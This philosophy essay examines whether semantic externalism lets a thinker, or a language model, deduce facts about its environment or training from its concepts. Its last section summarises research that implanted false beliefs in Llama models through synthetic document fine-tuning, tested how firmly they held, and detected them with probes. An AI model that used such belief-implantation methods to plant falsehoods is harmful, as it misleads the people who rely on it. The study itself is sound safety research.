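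Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject the first premise. They think readers supply the meaning of a model's output, as someone might read a sentence into an ant's trail while knowing the ant said nothing. Stone and Stojnić argue that this view makes it hard to criticise chatbots properly. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT for advice about her essays, it told her it had read every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. Calling those statements false treats them as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that critics are joining in a useful pretence, but their criticism is then less direct, because it is about what readers would take the words to mean.

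### Weaker conditions, weaker conclusions

Taken literally, the corpus condition isn't necessary, even though it assumes the least about the world. A model could acquire the concept from Spanish text containing "agua" without ever encountering the English word "water". Changing the condition to require *some* word for water would turn it into the community condition, since a string of letters is a word for water only because people have used it that way.

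On another view, a concept consists of its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from patterns in text. Lyre calls this functional grounding and distinguishes it from social grounding in a community and causal grounding in things themselves. He thinks that models have a decent amount of functional grounding, but only weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. If the concept *water* required only functional grounding, internalists would be right, and the model could conclude nothing about its training from having the concept.

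*Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the more demanding idea that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, and that even their new sentences inherit meaning from text written by people. On this view, the world must contain meaningful text, not just strings of letters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopy of a book is meaningful only because copying preserves what the author wrote, and they doubt that language models preserve meaning in this way. Lederman and Mahowald identify another difficulty, that models sometimes use new names for new things. A new name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. If models can introduce names themselves, some of their concepts may not require anyone to have had them before.

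Apart from the sensor condition, these requirements run roughly from strongest to weakest. Someone who thinks that the concept of water requires writers who had encountered water must also accept that it requires a community with the concept, since those writers would have had it, and that it requires meaningful text, since they would have written some. A weaker condition makes the dependence thesis easier to accept, because fewer imaginable cases count against it. A community of chemists who had worked out that water was possible, but had never come across any, would be a counterexample to the writer condition but not to the community condition. A model that worked this out for itself from texts about hydrogen and oxygen would be a counterexample to both, but it would still have learned from meaningful text.

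A weaker condition also makes the conclusion less informative. With the writer condition, a model could deduce that water had existed, the conclusion that seemed absurd in Oscar's case. With the community condition, it could deduce only that there had been other thinkers with the concept. If the concept requires only meaningful text, the model could deduce that someone had once written something meaningful, but it could deduce the same from any other concept that it could only have learned from text. That condition is no longer specific to water, and it leaves externalism close to the trivial view that McKinsey said no internalist would deny.

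For the concept *water*, the most defensible E is therefore the disjunction in step 2 of the model's argument, with chemistry added as the third alternative. The disjunction does not establish which of the three alternatives is true, so a model that deduced it could not conclude from it that water had ever existed.

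## Whether the link from concept to world can be known a priori

In Boghossian's version of the argument, Oscar has to know without investigation that having the concept *water* requires E. Brueckner objected in a 1992 reply to McKinsey that the Twin Earth story does not show even that water is necessary for having the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the story assumes that Oscar's dealings with water are enough to give him thoughts about water, and that his twin's dealings with XYZ are not. These assumptions do not rule out that Oscar could have acquired the concept some other way, without water.

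Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on what kind of link externalists have in mind.

### Logical and metaphysical implication

McKinsey's argument requires the link between Oscar's thought and E to be logical, not just metaphysical. "Fido is a puppy" logically implies "Fido is young", since anyone who understands both claims could deduce the second from the first. A glass that contains water must also contain H2O, but this link is only metaphysical, since nobody in 1750 could have deduced it.

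Burge's case for combining externalism with privileged access relies on an old criticism of Descartes. Descartes was certain that he existed and was thinking, but could doubt that any physical objects existed, so he inferred that he could have existed without a body. Antoine Arnauld replied that this does not follow, because Descartes's thoughts might have been physical even if he could not deduce anything physical from them. Burge thinks it is a similar mistake to infer that if Oscar knows his thoughts a priori, they can't depend on physical things that he knows only by investigation.

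McKinsey agrees that the inference is bad, but he had used the example of Oscar's mother to argue that externalism is trivial if the link is merely metaphysical. He later extended this argument to thinkers of any kind. On the metaphysical reading, a thought is independent of the environment only if someone could have it while alone in the universe. If nothing complex enough to think could exist alone, which may be true, then every thought would depend on the environment, even wondering whether God exists.

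Brueckner had suggested a requirement specific to the content of water thoughts. In *Accepting the Consequences of Anti-Individualism* (1994), McKinsey replies that he was criticising the general thesis that many thoughts depend on external things, and that he never called such specific claims trivial. He adds that a specific claim, such as the claim that water thoughts require H2O, is philosophically interesting only because it supports a general one.

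But an externalist can generalise without including arithmetic by saying that many thoughts require something that the thinker's existence does not. In one definition that McKinsey tried and gave up, a thought depended on the environment only if the thought required the thinker not to be alone and the thinker's existence did not. Only someone who could have existed alone could have such a thought, and perhaps nobody could have existed alone. The problem seems to be that this external condition is so general. Oscar's thoughts about aluminium might require aluminium even though his existence doesn't, whether or not he could have existed alone. McKinsey's other attempts had similar problems, but the contrast between what a thought requires and what the thinker's existence requires at least seems to separate aluminium from arithmetic. If it does, externalism could be interesting and true even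 if nobody could know a priori what a given thought requires.

### McKinsey's argument without a priori knowledge of the link

McKinsey's own argument does not require Oscar to know the link from concept to world a priori. McKinsey holds that an argument against combining externalism with privileged access will fail if it assumes that Oscar can know it a priori, because externalist claims rest partly on commonsense assumptions that things like water exist.

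McKinsey illustrates the point with Dave, who is thinking that Larry is a janitor. His thinking this logically implies that Larry exists. Claims about logic are usually knowable a priori, but McKinsey thinks this claim is an exception, because it is about Larry himself and wouldn't exist if Larry didn't. Dave therefore can't know a priori that the implication holds, or that if he is thinking that Larry is a janitor, then Larry exists.

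Closure of apriority avoids the problem, because it requires only that one claim in fact implies the other. Many readers thought McKinsey was using a different principle, which he also accepts and calls *closure under a priori knowable implication*: if a person can know P a priori, and can know a priori that if P then Q, then she can know Q a priori. But Dave cannot know the "if" claim a priori, so McKinsey needs a further principle to derive it. According to *partial closure*, if a person can know P a priori, and P logically implies Q, then she can know a priori that if P then Q.

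With these two principles, the example works as follows:

1. Suppose that Dave can know a priori that he is thinking that Larry is a janitor.
2. That claim logically implies that Larry exists.
3. By partial closure, Dave can know a priori that if he is thinking that Larry is a janitor, then Larry exists.
4. By closure under a priori knowable implication, he can know a priori that Larry exists.
5. He cannot know that a priori, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

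Step 3 contradicts what McKinsey said about Dave's actual situation, but McKinsey thinks it would be correct if step 1 were true. The only thing preventing Dave from knowing the "if" claim a priori was that it presupposes Larry's existence. If Dave could know a priori what he was thinking, he could know a priori that everything this presupposes was true, and he could work out the rest by logic. The two principles together entail closure of apriority, so readers can also use them to reach McKinsey's conclusion.

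On either route, the link still has to be logical. That is plausible for Larry. McKinsey thinks most names only pick someone out, so "thinks that Larry is a janitor" relates Dave to Larry much as "sits next to Larry" would. McKinsey also has a theory on which "thinks that water is wet" relates a thinker to water in the same way. But the Twin Earth story alone doesn't establish that theory, so Brueckner's question about what the story proves still applies.

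### Boghossian's conditions

Boghossian's argument requires Oscar to know the link from concept to world a priori. He asks what Oscar would have to know to run a Twin Earth test on one of his own words. Not every word would pass. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls a word "Twin-Earthable" if two twins could apply it to different things without deferring to other speakers. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" is not.

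Boghossian argues that Oscar can check three conditions from his armchair:

- **The concept is atomic**, meaning that it isn't built out of other concepts. If *water* were put together from *colourless*, *liquid* and so on, it would apply to different things on the two planets only if one of those parts did.
- **The word aims to name a natural kind.** If Oscar used "water" for any clear liquid that people drink, it would cover XYZ too, and the chemical difference would be irrelevant.
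- **The user is chemically indifferent**, with no view about what the liquid is made of. Otherwise Oscar might believe that it was H2O and his twin that it was XYZ, and they would not be the same inside.

According to privileged access, Oscar can know a priori what he believes and intends. So he can know a priori that he has no beliefs about the chemistry of water and that he intends "water" to name a kind, and the last two conditions require only this. It is less obvious that he can know a priori that the concept is atomic, since philosophers have often spent years looking for a concept's definition before deciding that it had none. Boghossian replies that something can be a priori and still be difficult, as many mathematical theorems are. He can't see how information about the external world could bear on whether a concept has parts.

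Jessica Brown also thinks externalism conflicts with privileged access, but she disagreed with him about this. As Noordhof points out, she had argued that externalists are right to deny that people can know a priori which of their concepts are atomic, or which are concepts of natural kinds.

A more damaging objection concerns another of the test's assumptions, that water and XYZ are different substances. Boghossian calls this the least controversial assumption and then leaves it out. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* argues that Oscar cannot know it a priori. He can stipulate either that XYZ is not water or that it looks and tastes exactly like water. To stipulate both, he has to assume that there is more to being water than looking and tasting like it, and he hasn't investigated whether there is.

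Boghossian could answer that if *water* is atomic, meaning that it has no parts, it can't just mean "colourless, tasteless liquid". But an atomic concept can still apply to exactly the things a description fits. The paper imagines someone who learns the concept *bachelor* first. She later learns *unmarried* as what bachelors and spinsters share, and *male* as what bachelors and husbands share. Her concept of a bachelor isn't built from the other two, yet it applies to all and only unmarried men. So Oscar could know that his concept *water* was atomic without knowing that water had a hidden nature.

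A more cautious claim may still be a priori, namely that *if* water has a hidden nature, another substance could look just like it. But Oscar would have to investigate to find out whether water has a hidden nature. A related demand is that a word must actually name a kind, not merely be meant to. Boghossian answers this demand by imagining a planet where "water" applies to nothing. Nuccetelli, in *What Anti-Individualists Cannot Know A Priori*, holds more generally that no way of understanding a priori knowledge produces the conflict.

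### Getting the concept without water

Boghossian's requirement that Oscar be ignorant of chemistry is also meant to exclude a case that Burge described in 1982. People on a waterless planet are under the illusion that a liquid fills their rivers and comes out of their taps. Hydrogen and oxygen exist there but are so rare and widely scattered that they have never combined. The planet's chemists theorise that the liquid is H2O. Burge thinks these people have the concept *water*, and that a single isolated person could acquire it by forming the same hypothesis.

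Ball traces how some externalists have tried to find a requirement that allows for such cases. Colin McGinn had noticed that chemists could have the concept *H2O* without encountering any. He suggested that only atomic concepts require contact, which would exempt *H2O* because it is built from *hydrogen*, *two* and *oxygen*. But the concept *water* seems no more complex on Burge's planet than on Earth, and people there can have it without having the concept *H2O*. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye proposed instead that a thinker must have interacted either with the kind or with the kinds that make it up.

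Ball replies that this is too strict. The same chemists could go on to theorise about mirabilite, a crystal made of sodium sulphate and water. They have never encountered water, but it is implausible that they could think about water and not about mirabilite. The obvious solution is to count the ingredients of ingredients as well, but then the requirement no longer explains why Oscar's twin on Twin Earth lacks the concept *water*, which is what externalists wanted it to explain. In Putnam's story, the twin could come across hydrogen and oxygen, so the requirement would not rule out his having the concept.

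Burge does not seem to have had a single requirement in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* gives contact with a kind as only one example of what could enable someone to think about it.

### Brown's agnostic thinkers

Brown's restriction to agnostic thinkers excludes Burge's chemists. She took the idea from Burge's remarks about Adam, who hopes there is water nearby but neither knows nor cares what water is made of. Burge found it incredible that Adam could have beliefs about water if there were no water and no other people.

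Brown applies similar reasoning to concepts other than those of natural kinds. Stubbs (2021), in *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge*, examines her example of a man who confidently applies "sofa" to sofas but is unsure about broad armchairs for one person. If other English speakers exclude such armchairs, so does his concept. If he had grown up among people who included them, he would have had a broader concept. But Brown argues that if he had always been alone, nothing would give him one concept instead of the other, so if he has the concept *sofa*, there must be other people.

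McKinsey had made the related point that Burge's arthritis case shows at most that thinking about arthritis with a poor understanding of the concept requires other speakers. Someone who understood the concept fully might not need them. Brown's restriction builds this limit into the argument, but Oscar then has to know a priori that the restriction applies to him.

Stubbs doubts that ignorance of chemistry is the same as being unsure what a concept applies to. He imagines a Confident Oscar, who knows no chemistry but is certain that water is whatever is the same stuff as the liquid around him. If Oscar hesitates over a sample, a chemist can settle it by telling him what the sample is made of. But the man with the armchairs could learn everything about their construction and still not know whether to call them sofas. Brown's argument applies more naturally to him than to Oscar.

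Even the isolated man with the armchairs may not be a problem for externalists. McLaughlin, Tye and Kevin Falvey replied that his concept could be vague, so that there was no fact about whether it covered broad armchairs. Brown then changed her definition of agnosticism. Under the new one, which Noordhof (2005) restates in *The transmogrification of a posteriori knowledge*, a person is agnostic if she is unsure whether her concept applies to something and there is a definite answer. This excludes vague concepts, but it also means that the person has to know a priori that there is a definite answer.

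Brown thought that people could sometimes know the link from concept to world a priori. Someone might know that a bureau is a particular type of furniture without knowing which type, seemingly just from having some grasp of the concept. In support, Brown argues that people can't reason reliably unless they know most of what follows from the meanings of their concepts. For example, someone who thought contracts had to be in writing would overlook evidence that two people had made one orally. Noordhof replies that it doesn't matter for reliable reasoning how people know such things. The person in the example could have learned about oral contracts from a lawyer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brown had conceded by 2004 that under her new definition, Oscar can no longer know a priori whether he is agnostic.

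### Manufactured concepts

Falvey also offered a counterexample. Suppose someone decides to use the word "gliver" for both gold and silver. She knows nothing about the chemistry of either, so on Falvey's account she is agnostic about what makes something gliver. But the concept has a definite application, even though gliver is not a natural kind and nobody else uses the word. She could therefore conclude only that either her environment contains the kind, she belongs to a community that has the concept, or the concept is manufactured.

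Brown answered that the woman's uncertainty about gliver comes entirely from her uncertainty about gold and silver, and that she can know this a priori. The argument could therefore exclude such concepts.

Noordhof points out that someone who invented "gliver" might still use it years later without remembering that she had invented it. For all she could tell a priori, many of her other concepts might have the same origin. To rule this out for *bureau*, she would have to know that she had not made it up. If she remembers learning the concept from other people, her knowledge is empirical. If she infers it from having no memory of inventing the concept, Noordhof thinks that she also gains a reason to treat it as a shared concept that she may have misunderstood. She should then be less sure that it has the definite application she supposed.

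Noordhof seems right that she can't know a priori both that the concept has a definite application and that it is not her own invention. One could object that a public concept is more likely to have a definite application, because other people have settled what it covers. But she would have to learn from those people whether they had settled it.

### Ball's counterexample

Externalists could try adding the theorising chemist and the manufactured concept to the list of exceptions, but Ball describes a case that neither covers. Matter on a distant planet called Unearth is completely unlike ours, without protons or electrons. One liquid there looks, smells and tastes like water. The people know no chemistry, but they are good astronomers with a system of coordinates for locating planets. For religious reasons, they believe that a similar liquid exists on the planet at certain coordinates, which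 happen to be Earth's. One of them introduces the word "schmwater" for whatever that liquid is.

Ball argues that "schmwater" expresses the concept *water*. The word refers to the same substance as "water" and could play much the same role in people's thinking, and visitors from Earth would probably translate it as "water". Yet the person who introduced it had no contact with water or any of its ingredients, and no theory of what water was made of. The example also doesn't require anyone else on the planet to have had the concept.

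One might object that she has only an abbreviation for a description. Ball answers that later speakers could use the word without knowing the description, and might even believe that their ancestors had once found the liquid. But those speakers belong to a community with the concept, so they are not counterexamples to Brown. The only counterexample is the first speaker, who does know the description. Ball has a better reply for her case, taken from Kripke. Someone who introduced the word "gold" for the substance in a particular pile would not mean "the substance in that pile", because gold could have been somewhere else. Likewise, schmwater would still have been schmwater if it had never been found on Earth.

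If Ball is right, having the concept *water* would not be enough for Oscar to work out that his history included water or other people who had the concept.

### A model that has read chemistry

A language model trained on text that identifies water as H2O is neither chemically indifferent nor agnostic in Brown's original sense. Boghossian's test requires twins who are the same inside, but this model's twin would have been trained on Twin Earth's chemistry books, in which the liquid is XYZ. Different texts would normally produce different weights, so an internalist could say that the weights explain any difference between the two models' concepts. Prompting a model to answer as if it knew no chemistry wouldn't help, because that wouldn't change its weights.

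Developers could avoid this by removing chemistry from the training data. But the model would still have acquired its concept from people's writing, a possibility that Boghossian sets aside in Oscar's case. At best it could reach his disjunctive conclusion about water or other speakers. Boghossian notes that not every speaker can have acquired the concept from someone else, so the model might reason that somebody must have had it first. That person may have encountered water, but may also have been one of Burge's chemists or, if Ball is right, a believer in schmwater.

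An externalist might instead apply the test at the level of chemical elements. Suppose Twin Earth's chemistry books match ours letter for letter, including the formula "H2O", but describe elements that differ from hydrogen and oxygen in some way that no experiment has revealed. A model trained on their books could have the same weights as one trained on ours, and an externalist could say that the two had different concepts of water. But a model might have acquired its concept of water by combining the concepts *hydrogen* and *oxygen*, so it could conclude only that its training environment had included water, water's ingredients, or people with the concept. It would also have to know a priori that elements could differ in this hidden way, which raises the same difficulty as Oscar's assumption that there could be a substance just like water.

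The other two conditions are no easier for a model to check. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a model can intend a word to name a natural kind. As for atomicity, McLaughlin and Tye, whom Ball quotes, think the notion makes most sense if thoughts are like sentences in an inner language, with atomic concepts as its simplest words. It isn't obvious what would count as such a word in a neural network. Researchers might find out by examining the network's internal activity, but the model couldn't use that method to find out a priori.

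Noordhof's point about forgetting also applies more strongly to AI models. A woman who invents a word may remember doing so for years, but training adjusts a model's weights without recording which concepts came from which documents, or which ones the model put together from others. If a model has a concept like *gliver*, it may have no memory of where the concept came from.

The alternatives in step 2 of the model's argument already include water, people with the concept, and chemistry. Ball's case suggests adding a description that picks out water, and Falvey's suggests adding, for some concepts, the materials to make them up. To know a priori that one of the alternatives must hold, the model would have to know that the list was complete. Philosophers keep finding new alternatives by thinking of new cases, which is a reason to doubt that the list is complete. The model could complete it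 by adding "or anything else that would have given me the concept", but then it would learn nothing about its training.

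## Concepts that refer to nothing: the Dry Earth objection

Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but no such substance exists. They meant the word "phlogiston" to name a natural kind, and they could not have discovered by reflecting on what they meant that it failed to name one. Oscar seems to be in the same position with "water". He may know a priori that he means the word to name a kind, but not that it names one.

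Boghossian regards this as the most important challenge to his argument, and he examines it by imagining a planet called Dry Earth. Its people are the same inside as people on Earth, ignoring the water in human bodies. It seems to them that a clear, tasteless liquid runs in their rivers and taps, and they confidently call it "water", but the liquid is an illusion and the rivers and taps are dry. Unlike the chemists on Burge's waterless planet, they have no theory about what the liquid is made of.

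### Why Dry Earth seems to help externalists

Oscar can't rule out that he lives on Dry Earth by running a Twin Earth test on his word, because words that refer to nothing also pass the test. There could be a planet whose people are the same inside as the early chemists, but where burning wood does give off a substance that they call "phlogiston". Their word would apply to that substance, while the same word on Earth applies to nothing, and this difference is enough for "phlogiston" to pass the test.

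The Dry Earth case threatens Boghossian's first premise, that Oscar has the concept *water* only if water exists. Suppose that on Dry Earth "water" expresses a concept, which philosophers call *dwater*. If Oscar's double there makes Boghossian's argument in the same words, his first premise is false, because he has the concept *dwater* and there is no dwater. Oscar's own premise may be true, but he seems unable to know this unless he first finds out by investigation that he isn't on Dry Earth. Externalism and privileged access could then both be true without giving him a proof that water exists.

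Dry Earth would undermine McKinsey's version only by showing that the link between concept and world isn't a logical one.

### Boghossian's reply

Boghossian replies that externalists cannot say what concept the people on Dry Earth have. He argues that any such concept would have to be either compound or atomic, and that externalists can accept neither. He doesn't argue that these people lack a concept simply because their word has no referent, since externalists hold only that words with different referents express different concepts, which leaves open whether a word with no referent expresses one.

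The compound option is more natural, and Boghossian himself finds it plausible. Perhaps people on Dry Earth use "water" to mean something like "the clear, tasteless liquid in our rivers and taps", and are wrong to think there is any. But the Twin Earth argument assumes that *water* is an atomic concept on Earth. Externalists would have to say that the word expresses an atomic concept on one planet and a compound one on the other, even though it plays the same role in people's thinking on both. Boghossian thinks that whether a concept has parts depends only on how it is put together in the thinker's mind, so the absence of water could make no difference.

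If the concept is atomic, something must determine what it would apply to. In Oscar's case, externalists can point to the liquid that he and other speakers have encountered. On Dry Earth there is no such liquid, so nothing determines what people there are claiming when they say that water is wet. Externalists insist that a concept must have definite conditions of application, so Boghossian concludes that they must deny that "water" expresses any concept on Dry Earth.

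An externalist could then know a priori that a word like "water" expresses a concept only if it names something. Boghossian holds that privileged access includes knowing whether one's word expresses a concept. So Oscar can again work out that water must have existed at some time.

By the same reasoning, if the word "phlogiston" expressed no concept, and Georg Stahl, who named it, could tell a priori whether it did, he could have refuted his own theory just by noticing that he had no thoughts about phlogiston. Boghossian can accept this consequence, because he is arguing that externalism and privileged access together lead to absurd results. But Stahl surely had thoughts about phlogiston, which is a problem for externalists whatever they think about self-knowledge.

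### Ghosts, phlogiston and Segal's dilemma

Segal (2000), in "World Dependence and Empty Concepts" (in *A Slim Book about Narrow Content*), argues that empty concepts are too common and too important to deny. The Fang, who live mainly in Gabon and Cameroon, believe that ancestor ghosts called bekong live in hidden villages and breed wild animals. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who also studied how Fang children acquire the concept, found that the Fang treat bekong as a kind. If a story gives one ghost a power, they assume that most ghosts have it. It is hard to explain what the Fang say and do without supposing that they have thoughts about bekong. Similarly, physicists who came to doubt that light travels through an invisible "ether" must have had a concept of what they doubted.

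Segal then argues that if a word can express a concept when it names nothing, it expresses the same concept when it names something. His example is ME, or chronic fatigue syndrome, whose cause doctors disagreed about when he was writing. In one possible future, the symptoms turn out to have many unrelated causes, and doctors conclude that there was never any such disease. In another, a single virus causes most cases. Peter, a patient, is internally the same in both. In the first future he has an empty concept of ME, so something about him and his surroundings must be enough to give him that concept. Segal thinks all of this is also present in the second future, where the only relevant difference is the virus. He concludes that Peter has the same concept in both futures and that the virus contributes nothing to it, though it may affect what the concept applies to.

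Externalists can reply that an absence may be one of the conditions for having an empty concept. An only child, for example, stops being one if her parents have a second child, even though what made her one is, in one sense, still present. Segal considers this reply coherent but implausible, because psychologists who study how people acquire a concept rarely care whether it is empty. That is a reason to think that Peter's concepts share something, but it doesn't show that they are the same in every respect.

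Segal also presents a dilemma about what an empty concept would apply to if things were different. The concept *ghost* might be necessarily empty, so that nothing could have been a ghost. This would match the externalist view that *water* applies to H2O and not XYZ in every possible situation, but most people would say that there might have been ghosts. Alternatively, *ghost* might apply to anything that fits the usual description of ghosts. Segal calls such a concept "motley" and agrees that this is the intuitive answer, but he thinks it is arbitrary for externalists to give it. On their view, a word should express a motley concept when people have used it for a mixture of things, not when they have used it for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a description fixes the content of an empty concept, the content seems to be the same whatever the environment contains,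 so externalism seems to be false of that concept.

Another of Segal's examples bears on step 2 of the model's argument. He imagines that exact copies of some thirsty Bedouins come into existence by accident on a planet without water and say that there is water beyond the dunes. Externalists may want to deny that these people have a concept of water, since they never acquired one. But externalists already allow that people can acquire concepts from samples, books, pictures, other speakers or theories, and that no single one of these is necessary. Segal finds it unprincipled to insist that at least one of them is needed. Step 2 makes the same kind of claim about training. Such a claim can be true, since people need food without needing any particular food, but it is clear what all foods have in common. Externalists would have to explain what the ways of acquiring a concept have in common that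 the accidental Bedouins lack.

### Korman's default conditionals

Korman (2006) argues in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth* that externalists can answer both Boghossian and Segal. He defines externalism as the claims that all possible samples of a natural kind share the physical make-up of the actual samples, and that nobody can have a concept of a natural kind without causal contact with samples of it. By his definition, a kind with no samples isn't a natural kind, so neither claim implies anything about *dwater*. Externalists can already say that *food* applies to things with very different chemical compositions, and they can say the same about an empty concept.

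This still leaves the question of what they *should* say about it. Korman's method is to ask whether a clear, drinkable liquid made of XYZ on another planet would be water, while varying what one supposes about Earth:

1. Suppose that the water on Earth is all H2O, as scientists believe. Then the XYZ isn't water. If the water on Earth had turned out to be all XYZ, H2O on other planets would not be water.
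2. Suppose that the Pacific is H2O, the Atlantic is a different substance, and the Mississippi is a third. Then the XYZ is water, and so is anything else that resembles water closely enough.
3. Suppose that there is no water on Earth, and that everyone has been under an illusion. Korman's own judgement is that the XYZ would be water. If the illusion faded and years later a clear liquid began to fall as rain, people could truly say that they had real water for the first time.

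Korman turns these judgements into what he calls default conditionals. If water has a uniform composition, "water" applies only to things with that composition. If its composition varies widely, or if there is no water, the word applies to anything with water's familiar appearance, taste and so on. People's intentions about how to use the word make these conditionals true, and they can discover this by reflection. The view is still externalist, because the environment determines which "if" clause is true and therefore which concept the word expresses. On an internalist view, the word would express the same concept in every case.

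People on Dry Earth are the same inside as people on Earth, so they have the same intentions. Since there is no liquid in their rivers, the last conditional applies, and their word expresses a motley concept. This answers Segal's charge that it would be arbitrary for an externalist to say so. It also answers Boghossian's question about what *dwater* applies to, because the conditional doesn't require speakers to have encountered a kind.

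Some externalists reject Korman's third judgement and think that if there had never been any water on Earth, nothing anywhere could have been water. But Segal's only objection to this option was that it is counterintuitive, so if their judgement is correct, the objection fails. Korman concludes that the dilemma fails either way. He is optimistic that the disagreement can be resolved, but if it reflects unclear intentions, there may be no fact about what *dwater* applies to, which would be uncomfortably close to what Boghossian said about the atomic option.

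Korman thinks *dwater* is atomic, but he also defends the compound option, arguing that whether a concept has parts can depend partly on things outside the thinker. Suppose that Oscar hears the word "H2O" as "aichtuwo" and learns that it is a name for water, without realising that the word has parts. If Burge is right about arthritis, Oscar shares the chemists' compound concept, while a double of Oscar living among people who use the same sound as a simple name would have an atomic concept. This example won't persuade anyone who rejects Burge's verdict. Korman also imagines someone who stipulates that a new word will express the atomic concept *two* if there are aliens, and the compound concept *the even prime* if there aren't. People can make such a stipulation, but it is less clear that it would give them a concept whose structure depends on whether there are aliens.

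On Korman's view, people can't always know a priori whether one of their concepts applies to a single kind or to anything that resembles it. For Oscar, this depends on whether the water around him has a uniform composition. He can still know by introspection that he has the concept *water*, as privileged access requires, but he can't deduce from this that water exists.

### Aiming to name a kind

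Jussi Haukioja is one of several other philosophers listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who have tried to explain how externalism could apply to empty concepts. He replies to Boghossian by distinguishing two meanings of "natural-kind concept". It can mean a concept that in fact picks out a natural kind, or one that is only meant to. If *water* is a natural-kind concept in the first sense, the kind must exist, but Oscar can't know a priori that *water* is such a concept. He may know a priori that it is one in the second sense, but that doesn't imply that water exists. On this reply, Boghossian's argument seems plausible only if one switches between the two meanings.

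Boghossian rejects this reply because he thinks externalists can make no sense of a concept that is meant to pick out a kind but fails to. Haukioja answers with an idea from two-dimensional semantics, which distinguishes what a word would apply to if the actual world turned out a certain way from what it applies to in merely imagined situations. As in Korman's method, one supposes that Earth itself is dry and then asks what "water" means. Haukioja argues, against Boghossian, that externalists can give this question a definite answer.

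Ted Parent defends the view that empty concepts are descriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspects that the arguments that a concept's structure is entirely in the head assume an internalist idea of logical form associated with Noam Chomsky. If so, they assume part of what externalists deny. Boghossian would still need to show that the environment can't affect whether a concept has parts, even though Parent's point doesn't show that it can.

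### Besson's criticism

Besson, in *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth* (2012), argues that none of these accounts works. Externalists can't say that "water" means the same on Dry Earth as on Earth. Dry Earth has no closer connection to Earth than to Twin Earth, so they would also have to say that the word means the same on Dry Earth as on Twin Earth. The word would then mean the same on Earth and Twin Earth, which externalists deny.

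Besson is also unpersuaded that the word has a descriptive meaning on Dry Earth. "Jade" names two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, so it makes sense to explain the word by a description of what they have in common. But when a word names nothing, there is nothing for a description to capture, and Besson considers it ad hoc to give the word a descriptive meaning. Doing so would also mean that the environment determines what *type* of meaning a word has. In *Externalism and a Posteriori Semantics*, Häggqvist and Wikforss (2007) call this idea "a posteriori semantics" and describe it as more radical than ordinary externalism.

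Another possibility is that "water" on Dry Earth names a kind with no samples, but Besson asks which kind that would be. Choosing water over XYZ would be arbitrary, since Dry Earth has neither. A kind peculiar to Dry Earth would need an underlying nature to distinguish it from others, and nothing determines what that nature would be. Some externalists have proposed that all empty words have the same referent, such as the property of being identical with nothing. But "water" and "phlogiston" would then share a referent on Dry Earth, although they seem to mean different things. Externalists could attribute the difference to the words' roles in people's thinking, but Besson regards this as a substantial concession to internalism.

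The remaining option is that empty words are meaningless. Besson thinks this view is more defensible than most externalists suppose, though they would still have to explain why people seem to understand such words and communicate with them. The view would also revive Boghossian's argument. If externalists knew a priori that empty words express no concepts, and Oscar knew a priori that his word expressed one, he could again conclude that water had existed.

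Besson's objections don't refute Korman's account. The account doesn't require "water" to name a kind that has no samples. Korman can also answer the charge that a description is ad hoc, since on his view people already intend their word to apply to anything watery if there turns out to be no water. The account's weakness is that it relies on judgements about a very strange situation. Besson doubts that people have a clear intuition that "water" would mean something different on Dry Earth.

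Blocking Boghossian's argument doesn't require a complete theory of empty concepts. Boghossian needs Oscar to know a priori that "water" would express no concept on Dry Earth. Oscar can't know this if some account on which the word does express a concept might be true and nothing he knows a priori rules that account out. The example of phlogiston makes it hard to believe that every such account is false.

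### Language models trained on invented facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a project that included Anthropic researchers, uses synthetic document fine-tuning to train language models on false claims. The researchers first wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true. A language model then generated news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents consistent with that description. For each claim, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

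They tested 24 false claims of four types. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour. The third type were plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last type contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

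Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether the models believed the claims or only repeated them. After training on documents that said cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models often relied on the false claims in these tasks, though less so when a claim was obviously false. By contrast, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that training models on liberal or conservative conversations affected their answers less as the questions became less related to the training material.

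The researchers also told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to common sense. The models then gave answers based on the false claims only slightly less often. Most also kept their beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Models that had merely received a false claim in a prompt were much more likely to abandon it. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, more reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in the claims. But the beliefs were not always stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

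The models' internal activity contained more information than their answers showed. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, on general knowledge. These probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then gave a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained new probes specifically to distinguish truths from falsehoods, including the implanted ones. The new probes caught most of the false claims, even on topics left out of their training. They missed all the false claims about events after the original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

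A probe's success does not show that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of this difference. Slocum and colleagues note that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the technique might use such clues to infer which of its beliefs were false. The model would then be reasoning from evidence, so it would not know a priori that a belief or concept was defective.

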